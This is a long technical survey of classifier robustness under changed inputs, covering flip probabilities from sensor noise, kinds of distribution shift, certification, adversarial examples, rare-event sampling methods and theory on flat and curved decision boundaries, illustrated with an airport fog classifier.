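# Classifier reliability under changed inputs: natural perturbations, distribution shift, formal certification and testing in the wild

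## Four questions about a classifier whose inputs change

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an X-ray or a row of sensor readings, and returns one label from a fixed list. A training algorithm adjusts the function until its labels agree well with the correct labels on a set of past cases, the training data. Engineers then measure its error on cases they held back, the test data. Once the classifier is in use, its inputs may differ from all of these examples, for instance because a sensor is faulty or a hospital has bought a new scanner. "Robustness" usually means how well a classifier handles such changes, but researchers use the word for several properties, and a classifier can have one of them without the others.

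A classifier that warns an airport of poor visibility is a simple example. The input x is a list of weather readings, such as humidity, temperature and wind speed. The output f(x) is "poor" or "good", and the correct label y is what the airport's weather station observes. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, built such a classifier for Graz in Austria, with ten weather variables as input and a visibility threshold of 10 kilometres between the labels. If each reading is one axis of a space, every weather situation is a point in that space. The classifier labels points in one region "poor" and the rest "good", and the border between the two is its decision boundary. Changing a reading moves the point, and the output changes only if the point ends up across the boundary.

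Test error is a guide to future error only if the training cases, the test cases and all later cases are independent draws from one probability distribution P over pairs of readings and labels. Statisticians call this assumption "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. Freiesleben and Grote (2023) point out in *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical study of robustness in machine learning, that developers mostly justify the assumption from knowledge of their field, because testing it statistically on inputs with many dimensions takes vast amounts of data and computing.

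### Four measurements

Suppose the classifier has just answered "poor", and the duty officer wonders whether the instruments' own error could have produced that answer. Write δ for a random error that might have entered the readings, and pₓ for the distribution of such errors at x. The quantity the officer wants is

P( f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) ), with δ drawn from pₓ.

This is the flip probability. The error distribution carries the subscript x because, as Scher and Trügler note, a temperature sensor may be noisier on hot days than on cold ones, and a percentage cannot exceed 100. (The formula they print divides by the wrong quantity, apparently by a slip; their sampling procedure estimates the probability given here.)

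The airport's owner has other worries. She wants to install the same classifier at a second airport, on the coast, where readings and visibility follow some other distribution Q. For her the relevant number is the expected error

E[ 1{f(X) ≠ Y} ], with (X, Y) drawn from Q,

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false.

A safety regulator may want a proof instead of an estimate. Let S(x) be a perturbation set, for instance every list of readings with humidity within two points of the measured value and temperature within half a degree. The claim to prove is

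f(x′) = f(x) for all x′ in S(x).

A proof of this property is called a certificate. For images, researchers usually define S(x) by setting a maximum distance from x. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, a survey of 380 papers, list three common ways to measure this distance: the number of values that differ, the Euclidean distance, and the largest change to any single value.

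Finally, somebody can simply keep score. Over the n cases that arrive after installation, the observed failure rate is

(1/n) Σ 1{f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ}.

This doesn't require a model of how the new readings differ from the old ones. In practice, the count may also include cases where a broken or missing reading left the classifier with no usable answer.

| Measurement | What varies | What it judges | Average or worst case | Correct labels needed? |
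|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip probability | One input, by chance | One prediction | Average, weighted by how likely each error is | No |
| Expected error under Q | The whole population | The classifier | Average over cases | Yes |
| "For all" statement | One input, within a set | One prediction | Worst case | No |
| Failure rate in use | Whatever happens to change | The classifier where it is installed | Average over the cases observed | Yes, afterwards |

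Suppose a classifier answers "poor" whenever humidity is above 95%. The sensor shows 97%, and its error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. An error of more than two points downward would flip the answer, and the probability of that is about 2.3%. No error within 1.5 points can flip it, but an error of three points can. The prediction is therefore fairly safe from sensor noise but fails a worst-case test that allows errors of up to three points. None of these figures depends on whether there was any fog. At an airport where smoke or blowing dust cuts visibility, the rule could be wrong on most days with poor visibility without any change in the flip probabilities.

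The point about labels implies that a classifier can be perfectly robust and still be wrong. One that answers "good" whatever the readings has a flip probability of zero and satisfies every "for all" statement, even though it is wrong every foggy morning. *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness* (Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen, 2021) adopts this as a principle. It treats robustness and accuracy as separate properties, and the constant classifier is always maximally robust.

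In their framework, the flip probability and the worst-case claim are closely related. If the perturbations are spread evenly over a ball around x and the decision boundary is reasonably well behaved, a flip probability of exactly zero is equivalent to the "for all" statement over that ball. The condition on the boundary rules out cases such as a single isolated point with a different label, which a random draw would almost surely miss. But sampling cannot establish with certainty that the flip probability is zero rather than, say, one in a billion.

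Knowing how often perturbations flip a classifier's answers can also give a limited guarantee about its accuracy. Suppose a classifier is 92% accurate, random perturbations flip its answers with an average probability of 3%, and they change the correct label with a probability of at most 1%. Tibo and colleagues prove that its accuracy on the perturbed data is then at least 92 − 3 − 1 = 88%. The result holds for the old population with perturbations added, so it doesn't help the owner of the coastal airport, whose readings are not the inland readings plus noise.

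### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. The attacker starts from an input x that the classifier labels correctly and looks for the nearest input x′ that it labels differently. Scher and Trügler formulate this as minimizing the distance d(x′, x) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x). In images the alteration is often too small to see. The attacker chooses it to exploit how the particular classifier works, though it may look like random noise.

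One adversarial example inside S(x) refutes the "for all" statement. It may hardly affect the flip probability, because the inputs that fool the classifier can occupy a tiny part of the space that chance errors rarely reach. Researchers disagree about whether these inputs are that rare. According to Scher and Trügler, the researchers who first described adversarial examples in neural networks suggested that they had extremely low probability, but Goodfellow and co-authors soon rejected this explanation and attributed them to the networks' nearly linear behaviour.

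### Kinds of distribution shift

Moving a classifier to another airport can change its data in several ways. The joint distribution of readings and labels can be factored as P(X)·P(Y|X) or as P(Y)·P(X|Y), and the standard types of shift differ in which factor stays fixed. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(X) changes, but P(Y|X), the chance of each label given the readings, does not. For example, the coast has more humid days, but the same readings give the same chance of each label as they do inland. Under label shift, the frequency of the labels P(Y) changes, but P(X|Y) does not. For example, fog is more common on the coast, but foggy weather produces the same range of readings, equally often, as it does inland. Under concept shift, P(Y|X) itself changes. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes this as a change in the definition of the labels,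 which would happen if the coastal airport called visibility "poor" only below 5 kilometres.

What a classifier's outputs reveal after a shift depends on what has stayed the same. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia classifier trained on data in which 0.1% of patients are sick. Some months later, it predicts pneumonia for 5% of X-rays. With labels for the old data only, they write, nobody can tell whether the classifier is still accurate or how many patients are really ill without assuming that something has stayed the same. If the disease has spread but still looks the same on an X-ray, the change is a label shift, and the true rate may well be above 5%, because pneumonia was rare in the classifier's training data.

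Such a shift can change P(Y|X) substantially. Suppose a certain pattern of readings occurs in 80% of foggy hours and 4% of clear ones. If 1% of all hours are foggy, the probability of fog given the pattern is 17%. If 10% are foggy, it rises to 69%. A classifier that learned the first figure would badly underestimate the probability of fog in the second case, even though the instruments and the physics are unchanged.

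These definitions are not settled. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) defines label shift as a change in P(Y) with P(Y|X) fixed. Under that definition, P(Y) can change only if P(X) does, so label shift is a case of covariate shift. Freiesleben and Grote cite Lipton and his co-authors for the term, but illustrate it with COVID-19 variants that cause a dry cough less often than the original virus did. This changes the distribution of symptoms given the disease, which Lipton's definition holds fixed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) observes that authors often do not say what happens to the distributions their definition does not mention. If the coast has weather that never occurred in the training data, there is no old P(Y|X) for that weather to compare with the new one. *General and Estimable Learning Bound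 Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) shows that the usual definition of concept shift fails in this case, and replaces it with one that compares pairs of old and new inputs.

### Where the lines blur

Scher and Trügler set out to find the flip probability, and they distinguish this problem from several related ones. Their "real-world perturbations" arise by chance or accident, unlike adversarial attacks. They say that work on distribution shift is mainly about a classifier's overall accuracy, whereas they assess individual predictions. Certification gives a yes or no answer for a region with sharp boundaries, while they want a probability. Their conclusion also briefly distinguishes their problem from that of finding test sets that represent use "in the wild". They do not consider whether the original prediction was correct. Their example is an insurer who rejects an applicant and,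 when the applicant objects, wants to show that slightly different data would have led to the same decision.

They also concede that a complete separation from generalization and distribution shift is impossible. Their own list of perturbations includes data drift, alongside noise, measurement errors and data-processing errors. Drift is a gradual change in the population, so by the usual definitions it is a distribution shift. Shift also arises if the sensor errors that occur in use follow a different distribution from the pₓ that the analyst assumed. The computed flip probability is then wrong for reasons that no amount of sampling would reveal.

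Freiesleben and Grote look for what the different uses have in common. Robustness, in their account, is the relative stability of one thing, the target, under interventions on another, the modifier. The claim is complete only when it states a domain D of interventions and a tolerance α. In symbols, the target T is robust to the modifier M if

d( T, T | do(M = m) ) ≤ α for all m in D,

where do(M = m) means setting the modifier to m, and d measures how far the target has moved.

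The regulator's claim fits this definition, with the prediction as the target, the list of readings as the modifier, S(x) as the domain and a tolerance of zero. The move to the coast fits too, with accuracy as the target and the distribution of cases as the modifier. Unlike the expected error alone, the definition measures change from a starting point. An accuracy of 85% on the coast is a small drop from 86% inland but a serious drop from 99%.

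Flip probability does not fit the definition easily. The definition counts every m in the domain equally, so one error that changes the answer, however unlikely, is enough to destroy robustness. Freiesleben and Grote assign methods that weight possibilities by their likelihood to a different field, uncertainty quantification. By that criterion, Scher and Trügler are not measuring robustness. Flip probability could be made to fit by treating the noise distribution as the modifier and the flip probability as the target. That would be useful to an airport unsure how noisy its sensors are, but the duty officer has a different question. The failure rate in use has a target but no domain, because nobody set the conditions under which the readings arrived. It shows how the classifier did under those conditions, but not how much further they could have changed before it failed.

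The philosophers Freiesleben and Grote also disagree with Tibo and colleagues about the classifier that always gives the same answer. They think analyzing a model's robustness is meaningful only once the model does well on ordinary test data. The disagreement is about how to use the word "robustness", and either usage is workable, but readers of a "robustness score" need to know which one it follows.

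It is often hard to tell which kind of change a claim about robustness covers. Tocchetti and colleagues found robustness "ill-defined" across the literature, with overlapping use of the terms natural perturbations, distribution shift and out-of-distribution data. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) has separate headings for distribution shift and noisy inputs, but puts poor image quality under the first and blur under the second. Scher and Trügler mention a draft taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST that uses "robustness" to mean working well in other settings and calls sensitivity to small input changes "reliability". *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026) keeps the input fixed and examines how far the classifier's learned probability distribution could move before one prediction changed.

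The confusion also appears in law. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure against attack. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read it as putting accidental causes under robustness and adversarial examples under cybersecurity. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) puts both data drift and adversarial attacks under robustness. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, rightly argue that any claim of robustness must specify what is robust and to what, but they also write that natural robustness "is also called distribution shift or out-of-distribution data".

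Equating robustness to noise with robustness to distribution shift has some basis, since adding sensor noise to every input changes the population of inputs. But most shifts are not noise on individual inputs. Tamponi and colleagues discuss a tuberculosis classifier trained on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested on American ones. Such a test measures how well the classifier works on another population. It doesn't show whether slightly more scanner noise would have changed the result for a particular patient, and a provider who treats the two properties as one could file the test as evidence of robustness to noise.

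## Sampling measurement error around a single input

To find out whether noise could have changed one particular answer, an analyst can add simulated noise to that input many times and count how often the answer changes. Scher and Trügler propose this for any classifier the analyst can run, even one whose inner workings nobody can inspect. The method does not need the training data, and it would work just as well on a set of rules somebody wrote by hand. It has three steps:

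1. Choose a probability distribution pₓ for the errors that could have entered this input x.
2. Draw N random errors from it.
3. Add each error to x, run the classifier on the results, and compute the fraction whose label differs from f(x).

That fraction is an estimate of the flip probability. One minus the flip probability is what Scher and Trügler call "real-world-robustness".

The first step requires knowledge of the application. For continuous readings, the simplest choice is a multivariate normal distribution, whose covariance matrix gives the variance of each reading's error and how much the errors of any two readings vary together. For categories, such as a cloud type that an observer enters, the analyst can use a table of the probabilities that each category changes into each of the others. The method also works for models that predict a number instead of a label, if the analyst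 sets a threshold above which a difference between predictions counts as a change.

With more and more draws, the fraction converges to an integral:

P( f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) ) = ∫ 1{ f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) } pₓ(δ) dδ

The indicator 1{…} picks out the errors that change the label, and pₓ(δ) weights each by how likely it is. The formula in Scher and Trügler's main text mistakenly divides by the integral of the indicator alone, which is the volume of the region where the label changes. The result is the average error density in that region, not a probability. For example, if the input is a single reading and the label changes only in an interval of width 0.01 that contains 2% of the errors, the probability is 0.02 but the printed formula gives 2. If the label changes everywhere beyond a straight boundary, the region is infinitely large and the formula gives zero for every input. The division does not appear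 in their appendix, where they solve two cases exactly, or in the integral in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* by Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018).

### Why the distance to the boundary is not enough

Suppose a classifier has two inputs whose errors are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the decision boundary is a straight line at distance 1, an error must exceed two standard deviations toward the boundary to cross it. This has a probability of 2.3%, as in the humidity example.

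A decision tree with two questions can produce a right-angled boundary. If the input lies inside the corner, at distance 1 from both sides, its label stays the same only if neither error crosses its side, which has probability 0.977 × 0.977 = 0.955. The flip probability is therefore 4.5%, almost double what it was before, although the nearest point with another label is just as far away. An input outside the corner, at distance 1 from the tip along the diagonal, has a flip probability of only 0.6%, because both readings have to move by at least 0.71 in the right direction at once.

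| Boundary | Distance to the nearest other label | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|
| Right angle, input outside, facing the tip | 1 | 0.6% |
| Straight line | 1 | 2.3% |
| Right angle, input inside | 1 | 4.5% |
| Circle around the input | 1 | 13.5% |
| Sphere around the input, with ten inputs instead of two | 1 | 94.7% |

The value in the last row is so high because small errors in ten readings add up. Their combined length is typically about 1.6, well beyond the boundary.

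Ranking two predictions by distance can even misidentify which is more likely to flip. An input 0.9 from a single straight boundary is closer to another label than the input inside the corner, but it is less likely to flip, with a probability of 3.6%.

The flip probability also depends on the direction of the errors. Suppose the error distribution is elliptical, with a standard deviation of 1 along its long axis and 0.25 along its short one, and a straight boundary lies at distance 1 from the input. The flip probability is 15.9% if the long axis points at the boundary and 8.5% if it is at 45 degrees. If the long axis runs parallel to the boundary, an error has to exceed four standard deviations to cross it, and the flip probability drops to 0.003%. In general, the relevant standard deviation is √(uᵀΣu), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the errors and u is the unit vector perpendicular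 to the boundary.

Correlated errors produce such ellipses in practice. Suppose a fog warning depends on the gap between temperature and dew point, the gap is one degree from the threshold, and both readings have an error of half a degree. The flip probability is 7.9% if the errors are independent but 0.08% if they have a correlation of 0.8, because the readings then tend to be too high or too low together and the gap changes less.

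These examples count against the common shortcut of measuring a prediction's robustness by the distance from its input to the counterfactual, which is the most similar input that gets a different label. Companies can use counterfactuals to explain decisions, for example by telling an applicant that with slightly more income, they would have got the loan. Finding a counterfactual is the same minimization problem as finding the nearest adversarial example. Sharma and co-authors proposed the distance to the counterfactual as a general robustness score in 2020. Scher and Trügler object that this score cannot rank predictions by their robustness to chance errors, and the arithmetic supports their objection. The ranking is right if the boundary is a single straight line and every input has the same error distribution, but it may be wrong otherwise.

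Measuring distance in standard deviations of the error is a partial repair. It handles tilted ellipses at a straight boundary but still ignores everything beyond the nearest point. Using the error density at the counterfactual as the score instead gives the same value for the straight line and the inside of the corner, although their flip probabilities are 2.3% and 4.5%.

### Flowers, radar and fog

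Scher and Trügler then checked whether the difference shows up with trained classifiers, starting with two standard datasets. They trained a random forest of ten shallow decision trees on two species from Iris, a collection of flower measurements. They trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units on Ionosphere, a set of radar returns, using the 32 continuous features that remained after they removed two categorical ones. They drew 10,000 errors for each test point and compared the resulting robustness with the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

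The two measures ranked the test points partly differently on both datasets. How well they agreed depended on the assumed size of the errors. The correlation peaked at a size that depends on the classifier and need not match the size of the actual errors in an application. The distributions of the two measures also differed. Many points had a robustness close to 1, because robustness barely increases with distance once a point is far from the boundary, whereas the distance score keeps growing.

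Scher and Trügler made up these error distributions for illustration. They tried errors of equal size in all features, then errors with a random covariance matrix of the same total variance. The choice made little difference on Ionosphere but changed the estimates on Iris, probably because Iris has fewer features. When a random covariance matrix is built their way, the variance in any one direction typically differs from the average by almost 60% with the four features of Iris, compared with about 25% with 32 features.

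Scher and Trügler had better information about the input errors for their fog classifier for Graz. Its inputs come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on a grid of 25-kilometre squares. They used hourly data for 2022 in a repeating four-week pattern: two weeks for training a two-layer neural network, one for validation and one for testing. ERA5 also contains an ensemble of ten alternative reconstructions of each hour, which differ where the weather is uncertain. Scher and Trügler used the spread of these ten members to calculate a separate covariance matrix for each hour, including the correlations between variables.

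Most fog predictions were very safe, with a robustness near 1, and none fell below 0.5, so no prediction in the test data was more likely than not to change. Scher and Trügler point out that this need not hold for every good classifier, because the training used only the best estimate of the weather and no information on its uncertainty. They also computed distances to adversarial examples, but those distances could not have shown that robustness never fell below 0.5.

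Each covariance matrix is estimated from ten ensemble members, which can vary around their mean in at most nine independent directions, but the classifier has ten inputs. The estimated error is therefore exactly zero in at least one direction, regardless of the real uncertainty, and sampling from a normal distribution with that covariance will never find a flip along it. Ten members also give only a rough estimate of the other variances. The flip probabilities for Graz are more realistic than those for Iris, but a larger ensemble could change them.

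### Does sampling fail with many inputs?

Estimating a probability doesn't require exploring the whole area around a test point, just as an opinion poll doesn't require interviewing the whole country. Scher and Trügler assume otherwise when they write that their method suits only inputs with few dimensions. They argue that it is "bound to fail" in high-dimensional spaces because exploring the whole area would take a huge number of samples. The area is certainly huge, since even a small black-and-white image of a handwritten digit can have more than 10²⁰⁰ neighbours (Mu and Lim, 2025, *Get Global Guarantees*).

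Each draw gives a 0 or a 1, and the estimate is the average of N independent draws. Its standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / N ),

where p is the true flip probability. The number of inputs does not appear. With a flip probability of 2.3% and 10,000 draws, the standard error is 0.15 percentage points, whether the classifier reads ten weather variables or a million pixels. It can never exceed half a point with that many draws. A grid would be a different matter: ten values for each of 32 features make 10³² combinations.

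Scher and Trügler's results agree with the formula. They repeated each estimation 20 times, and the correlation between any two runs was above 0.999 on both Iris and the 32-feature Ionosphere dataset. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) state in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* that the error does not depend on the dimension, though their abstract calls sampling inefficient "especially for high-dimensional inputs". They needed about 10,000 draws per image for both MNIST's handwritten digits (784 pixels) and CIFAR-10's small colour photographs (3,072 values).

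That can still be too slow for a large network, so Han and colleagues replace most of the draws with a formula. If the boundaries are straight and the errors are normally distributed, the flip probability can be calculated from a multivariate normal distribution, which accounts for errors that cross two boundaries at once. The formula also covers errors that are larger in some directions than in others. Because a network's boundaries are curved, Han and colleagues approximate them with straight ones, using either the network's slope at x or its average behaviour over a few noisy copies of x. For 50 photographs and a mid-sized network on an ordinary processor, plain sampling took an hour and 41 minutes, the slope approximation took 8 seconds, and the noisy-copy approximation took 41 seconds. Both approximations become less accurate as the errors grow, because a straight line fits a curved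 boundary less well over a wider area.

Han and colleagues found that the confidence score most networks already give with each label is a poor substitute for measuring robustness, though using it takes even less computation. They trained a small network to tell photographs with high robustness from those with low robustness, and it was right 92% of the time. When they trained it in the same way on high and low confidence, it was right 58% of the time, little better than guessing. The photographs with low robustness tended to show an object similar in colour to its background.

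### Flips too rare to see

A standard error of 0.15 percentage points is small enough for estimating a flip probability of 2.3%, but far too large for one of 0.001%. When the flip probability p is small, the standard error from N draws is about 1/√(pN) as a fraction of p, so reducing it to 10% of p takes about 100/p draws. At p = 0.001%, that means running the classifier ten million times to assess a single prediction.

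Often the analyst sees no flips. If each draw flips the label with probability p, the chance that N draws all leave it unchanged is (1 − p)ᴺ, or about e^(−pN). This chance falls to 5% when pN is about 3, so after N draws without a flip the analyst can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/N. With 10,000 draws the bound is 0.03%. If each of the 8,760 hourly fog predictions in a year had a flip probability that high, measurement error would change two or three of them on average. The near-perfect correlations between runs in Scher and Trügler's study do not rule out rare flips, because runs that all miss the same flips agree perfectly.

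Webb and colleagues estimate such probabilities with multi-level splitting, a technique from 1951 that breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. For a network, they measure how close an input is to flipping by subtracting the score of the original label from the highest score of any other label. The label flips when this difference reaches zero. The procedure starts like plain sampling, with N noisy copies of x. It keeps the 10% closest to flipping, duplicates them until there are N again, and moves each copy at random. The moves follow the error distribution, but the procedure rejects any that would take a copy further from flipping than the cutoff for that 10%. It repeats these steps until enough copies flip. If that takes four rounds and 30% of the final copies flip, the estimate is 0.1⁴ × 0.3, or 0.003%.

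If no measurement error can flip the label, the procedure would run forever, so it stops and returns zero once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum. A zero therefore doesn't prove that no such error exists. An estimate above zero always comes with actual inputs whose label flips.

Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had already proved that the network could violate 172 of 500 properties and could not violate the other 328. Splitting found violations of all 172 and none of the others. Plain sampling with ten billion draws missed eight of the 172 and took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for splitting. By the 3/N rule, ten billion draws without a violation show only that the probability of a violation is below about three in ten billion, so the misses are unsurprising.

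At the settings in this test, each round of splitting takes about ten million runs of the network, as many as plain sampling needs in total for a flip probability of one in 100,000. Splitting therefore saves computation mainly when flips are rarer or each round uses fewer moves. The number of values in each input also affects splitting, though not plain sampling, because the copies have to move through the input space. On CIFAR-10, whose images have about four times as many values as MNIST's, Webb and colleagues needed more moves to reach similar accuracy. Splitting still worked on a network with about two million parameters, taking 5 to 15 minutes per estimate and agreeing with an hour of plain sampling.

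*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turns the estimate into a test of whether the failure probability is below a critical level, with guarantees that hold for a finite number of samples. Mu and Lim object that such tests are hard to interpret because someone has to choose both a tolerated probability and a significance level. An airport, though, would have to decide how many changed warnings it can tolerate anyway. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) makes the search more efficient by using the network's gradients, which show the direction in which its scores change fastest, but it loses the advantage of treating the classifier as a black box.

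These estimators can also be badly wrong. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard splitting method with a million plain draws for each of 100 MNIST digits. The plain draws gave an average flip probability of 0.40%, while the standard method gave 0.96%, 2.4 times as high. Their own method, which learns from examples how close an input is to flipping, came within about 1% of the plain-draw average. The standard method also reported flips for 70 digits that they counted as having none, and versions of their own method did so for 20 to 37. Some of those flips may be real, because a million draws can miss a flip that has a probability of one in a million. Plain sampling is practical at a flip probability of 0.40%, so it can reveal the bias, but splitting is meant for much rarer flips, and there is usually nothing to check those estimates against.

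### One prediction or a whole dataset

Rare flips matter much less in an average over many inputs, which image benchmarks such as ImageNet-P and PRBench report. In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) explain that a few fragile inputs dominate the average, so a large relative error on the many safe ones hardly changes it, and the sampling errors of different inputs tend to cancel out. They found that a single noisy copy of each input was often enough. They also count wrong labels instead of changed ones, so a classifier that always gives the same answer no longer gets a perfect score.

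Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, likewise measure robustness over a whole dataset. They add normal noise to all its numeric inputs, compute the mean squared error of the network's predictions, and repeat this many times. Their robustness measure is the 95th percentile of these errors. For classifiers, they compute the error between the predicted probabilities and the correct labels, so the measure can get worse even if no predicted label changes. It does not measure how safe any individual prediction is.

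They plot the ratio of this value to the error without noise against the size of the noise. With noise in every numeric input, the ratio for MNIST reached 2 when the noise was 0.15 of each input's standard deviation. The ratio for breast cancer diagnosis reached 2 at 0.30, and the ratio for heart disease was still just under 2 at a full standard deviation.

These curves are informative, but the ranking that Levene and Harris derive from them is misleading. They rescale each curve to run from 0 to 1 so that they can compare shapes, which discards how much the error grew. Two small datasets, on cancer deaths and flu vaccination, rank as the most robust of the five on their index, even though error doubled at the lowest noise levels in those two, 0.05 and 0.07. The heart disease dataset, where error never doubled, ranks fourth.

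### Where the error distribution comes from

Drawing more samples cannot correct a wrong error distribution, and the distribution is harder to specify when there are many inputs. A covariance matrix has 55 separate entries for ten weather variables and 4.7 million for a CIFAR-10 photograph, and few people could say how the errors of two distant pixels are related. Assuming independent noise of equal size everywhere is simpler, but it can greatly distort the result. In the fog warning example, ignoring a correlation of 0.8 raised the estimated flip probability a hundredfold.

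Knowing the sensor's error is also not quite enough, because the likely true values depend on how common each value is. If a sensor with an error of one point shows 97% humidity, simulated readings spread evenly around 97%. But where 99% is far more common than 95%, the true humidity is more likely to be above 97% than below it. The ERA5 ensemble largely avoids this problem because its members are plausible states of the weather given the observations, not readings with noise added.

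Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* that the noise distribution is rarely known. They measure probabilistic robustness, the probability that a correct prediction stays correct under noise, averaged over the test images. For one CIFAR-10 network, with each pixel value changing by at most 16 steps out of 255, robustness was 95.3% under normal noise and 97.2% under uniform noise. They then trained a second network to search for the noise distribution that lowers robustness the most within the same limit. Under the distribution it found, robustness was 76.3%.

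They intend this as a cautious estimate for an assessor who doesn't know the noise. How cautious it is depends on which distributions the search is allowed to include. With no restriction, the noise could put all its probability on the worst change to each image, and the measure would become a worst-case test, which this network fails on practically every image. The 76.3% comes from noise that could depend on both the image and its correct label. A camera sensor has no access to the label, so the figure may be too pessimistic for ordinary noise.

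It is also not a lower bound, because the search did not reach the minimum. A search over noise that may depend on the image also covers noise that doesn't, so allowing the dependence should never raise the result. But in the experiments, robustness rose from 73.3% when the noise could depend on neither image nor label to 84.2% when it could depend on the image.

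## What theory says about noise, worst cases and shifted distributions

A flip probability describes a single prediction and ignores whether that prediction was right. Averaged over many inputs, however, it limits how much noise can change a classifier's error. Suppose the noise leaves the correct label alone, as sensor error does: a faulty humidity reading has no effect on whether there is fog. If the classifier is wrong about a noisy input, then either it was already wrong about the clean input or the noise flipped its answer. Therefore

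error on noisy inputs ≤ error on clean inputs + average flip probability.

When noise never changes a label, the accuracy guarantee of Tibo and colleagues limits the error on noisy data to the clean error plus the average probability that noise flips the prediction. The same reasoning gives a lower limit, the clean error minus that probability. A classifier with an error of 8% on clean data and an average flip probability of 3% will have an error between 5% and 11% on noisy data. The error can fall because a flip sometimes turns a wrong answer into the right one.

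The inequality also gives a guarantee under distribution shift, but only for the kind of shift that added noise produces. Noise leaves every case's label unchanged, so fog stays exactly as common as before. If the errors average zero and don't depend on the original readings, the average humidity reading also stays the same, and the readings can only become more spread out. A coast with more fog, or with humidity ten points higher, doesn't fit this description. Added noise is also not a covariate shift in general, because a sensor reading of 95% now comes from a mixture of true humidities, which changes the chance of fog at that reading.

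### Random noise against a flat boundary

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold, so its decision boundary is flat. Take one with 3,072 inputs, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph, and an input x at distance 0.5 from the boundary. Now add independent normal noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.25 to every value. The length of the noise vector is close to

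σ√n = 0.25 × √3072 ≈ 13.9,

almost 28 times the distance to the boundary. Yet the label flips only if the noise carries x more than 0.5 toward the boundary. The part of the noise that lies along any one direction is normal with standard deviation σ, so the flip probability is

Φ(−0.5 / 0.25) = Φ(−2) ≈ 2.3%,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Nearly all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary.

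An attacker can aim the whole change at the boundary, so a change of length just over 0.5 is always enough to cross it. If all the weights have the same size, each value changes by about 0.009, which is roughly two of the 255 brightness steps for a pixel scaled from 0 to 1. Random changes almost 28 times as large fail to cross the boundary 98% of the time.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, reverse this calculation. If a linear classifier errs on a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an image, the distance from the image to the nearest error is −σΦ⁻¹(μ). At σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noise vector is shorter than that with three inputs, at 0.17, but more than 20 times as long as that distance with 3,072 inputs, at 5.54.

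The same adversarial examples can be fairly common or very rare depending on the noise, which bears on the old dispute about whether they are extremely improbable. For the classifier above, noise of 0.25 per input crosses the boundary 2.3% of the time, but noise of 0.1 does so only about 3 times in ten million.

### Curved boundaries

Neural networks have curved boundaries, and curvature can change the result completely. If the boundary were a sphere of radius 0.5 around x, noise of length 14 would always cross it.

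Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how curved a boundary can be for the flat-boundary calculation to hold approximately. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance r from an input with d dimensions, the input has to move a distance of the order of √d × r in a random direction before its label changes, because only about 1/√d of a random movement is toward the boundary. They proved a similar result for curved boundaries that are flat enough. They measure flatness by the radius R of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side where it bends most.

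The condition becomes harder to meet as the number of inputs, d, grows. A point that travels √d × r, almost entirely sideways, passes over a stretch of boundary that bends by roughly d × r²/2R. This bend must be small compared with r, so R must be much larger than d × r/2. In the example with 3,072 inputs and r = 0.5, R must be much larger than 768.

Curvature is hard to measure in so many dimensions, so Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction directly. Their attacker can choose the worst change only within a randomly chosen subspace of m dimensions. In theory, this attacker needs a change of size √(d/m) × r, which is ten times r if m is 1% of d. For four image networks, the average measured change was between 1.00 and 1.10 times this prediction, for values of m from d down to d/100. So a network that fails under a tiny targeted change also fails under a modest change whose direction is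 mostly random. Because the reported averages stop at m = d/100, they support the theory better for partly random changes than for pure noise.

Ford and colleagues compared random noise with adversarial attacks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. For most images from CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet collection, the nearest error was about as far away as a flat decision boundary would predict from that noise level. A network trained on adversarial examples departed most from this prediction, with errors farther away than predicted.

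The relation is looser for individual images. At σ = 0.08, one network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, that rate would put it at distance 0.246 from the photograph, and an attack aimed at this label succeeded at 0.189. But an attack allowed any wrong label produced "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, so the rate of one wrong label under noise can't be used to estimate the distance to another.

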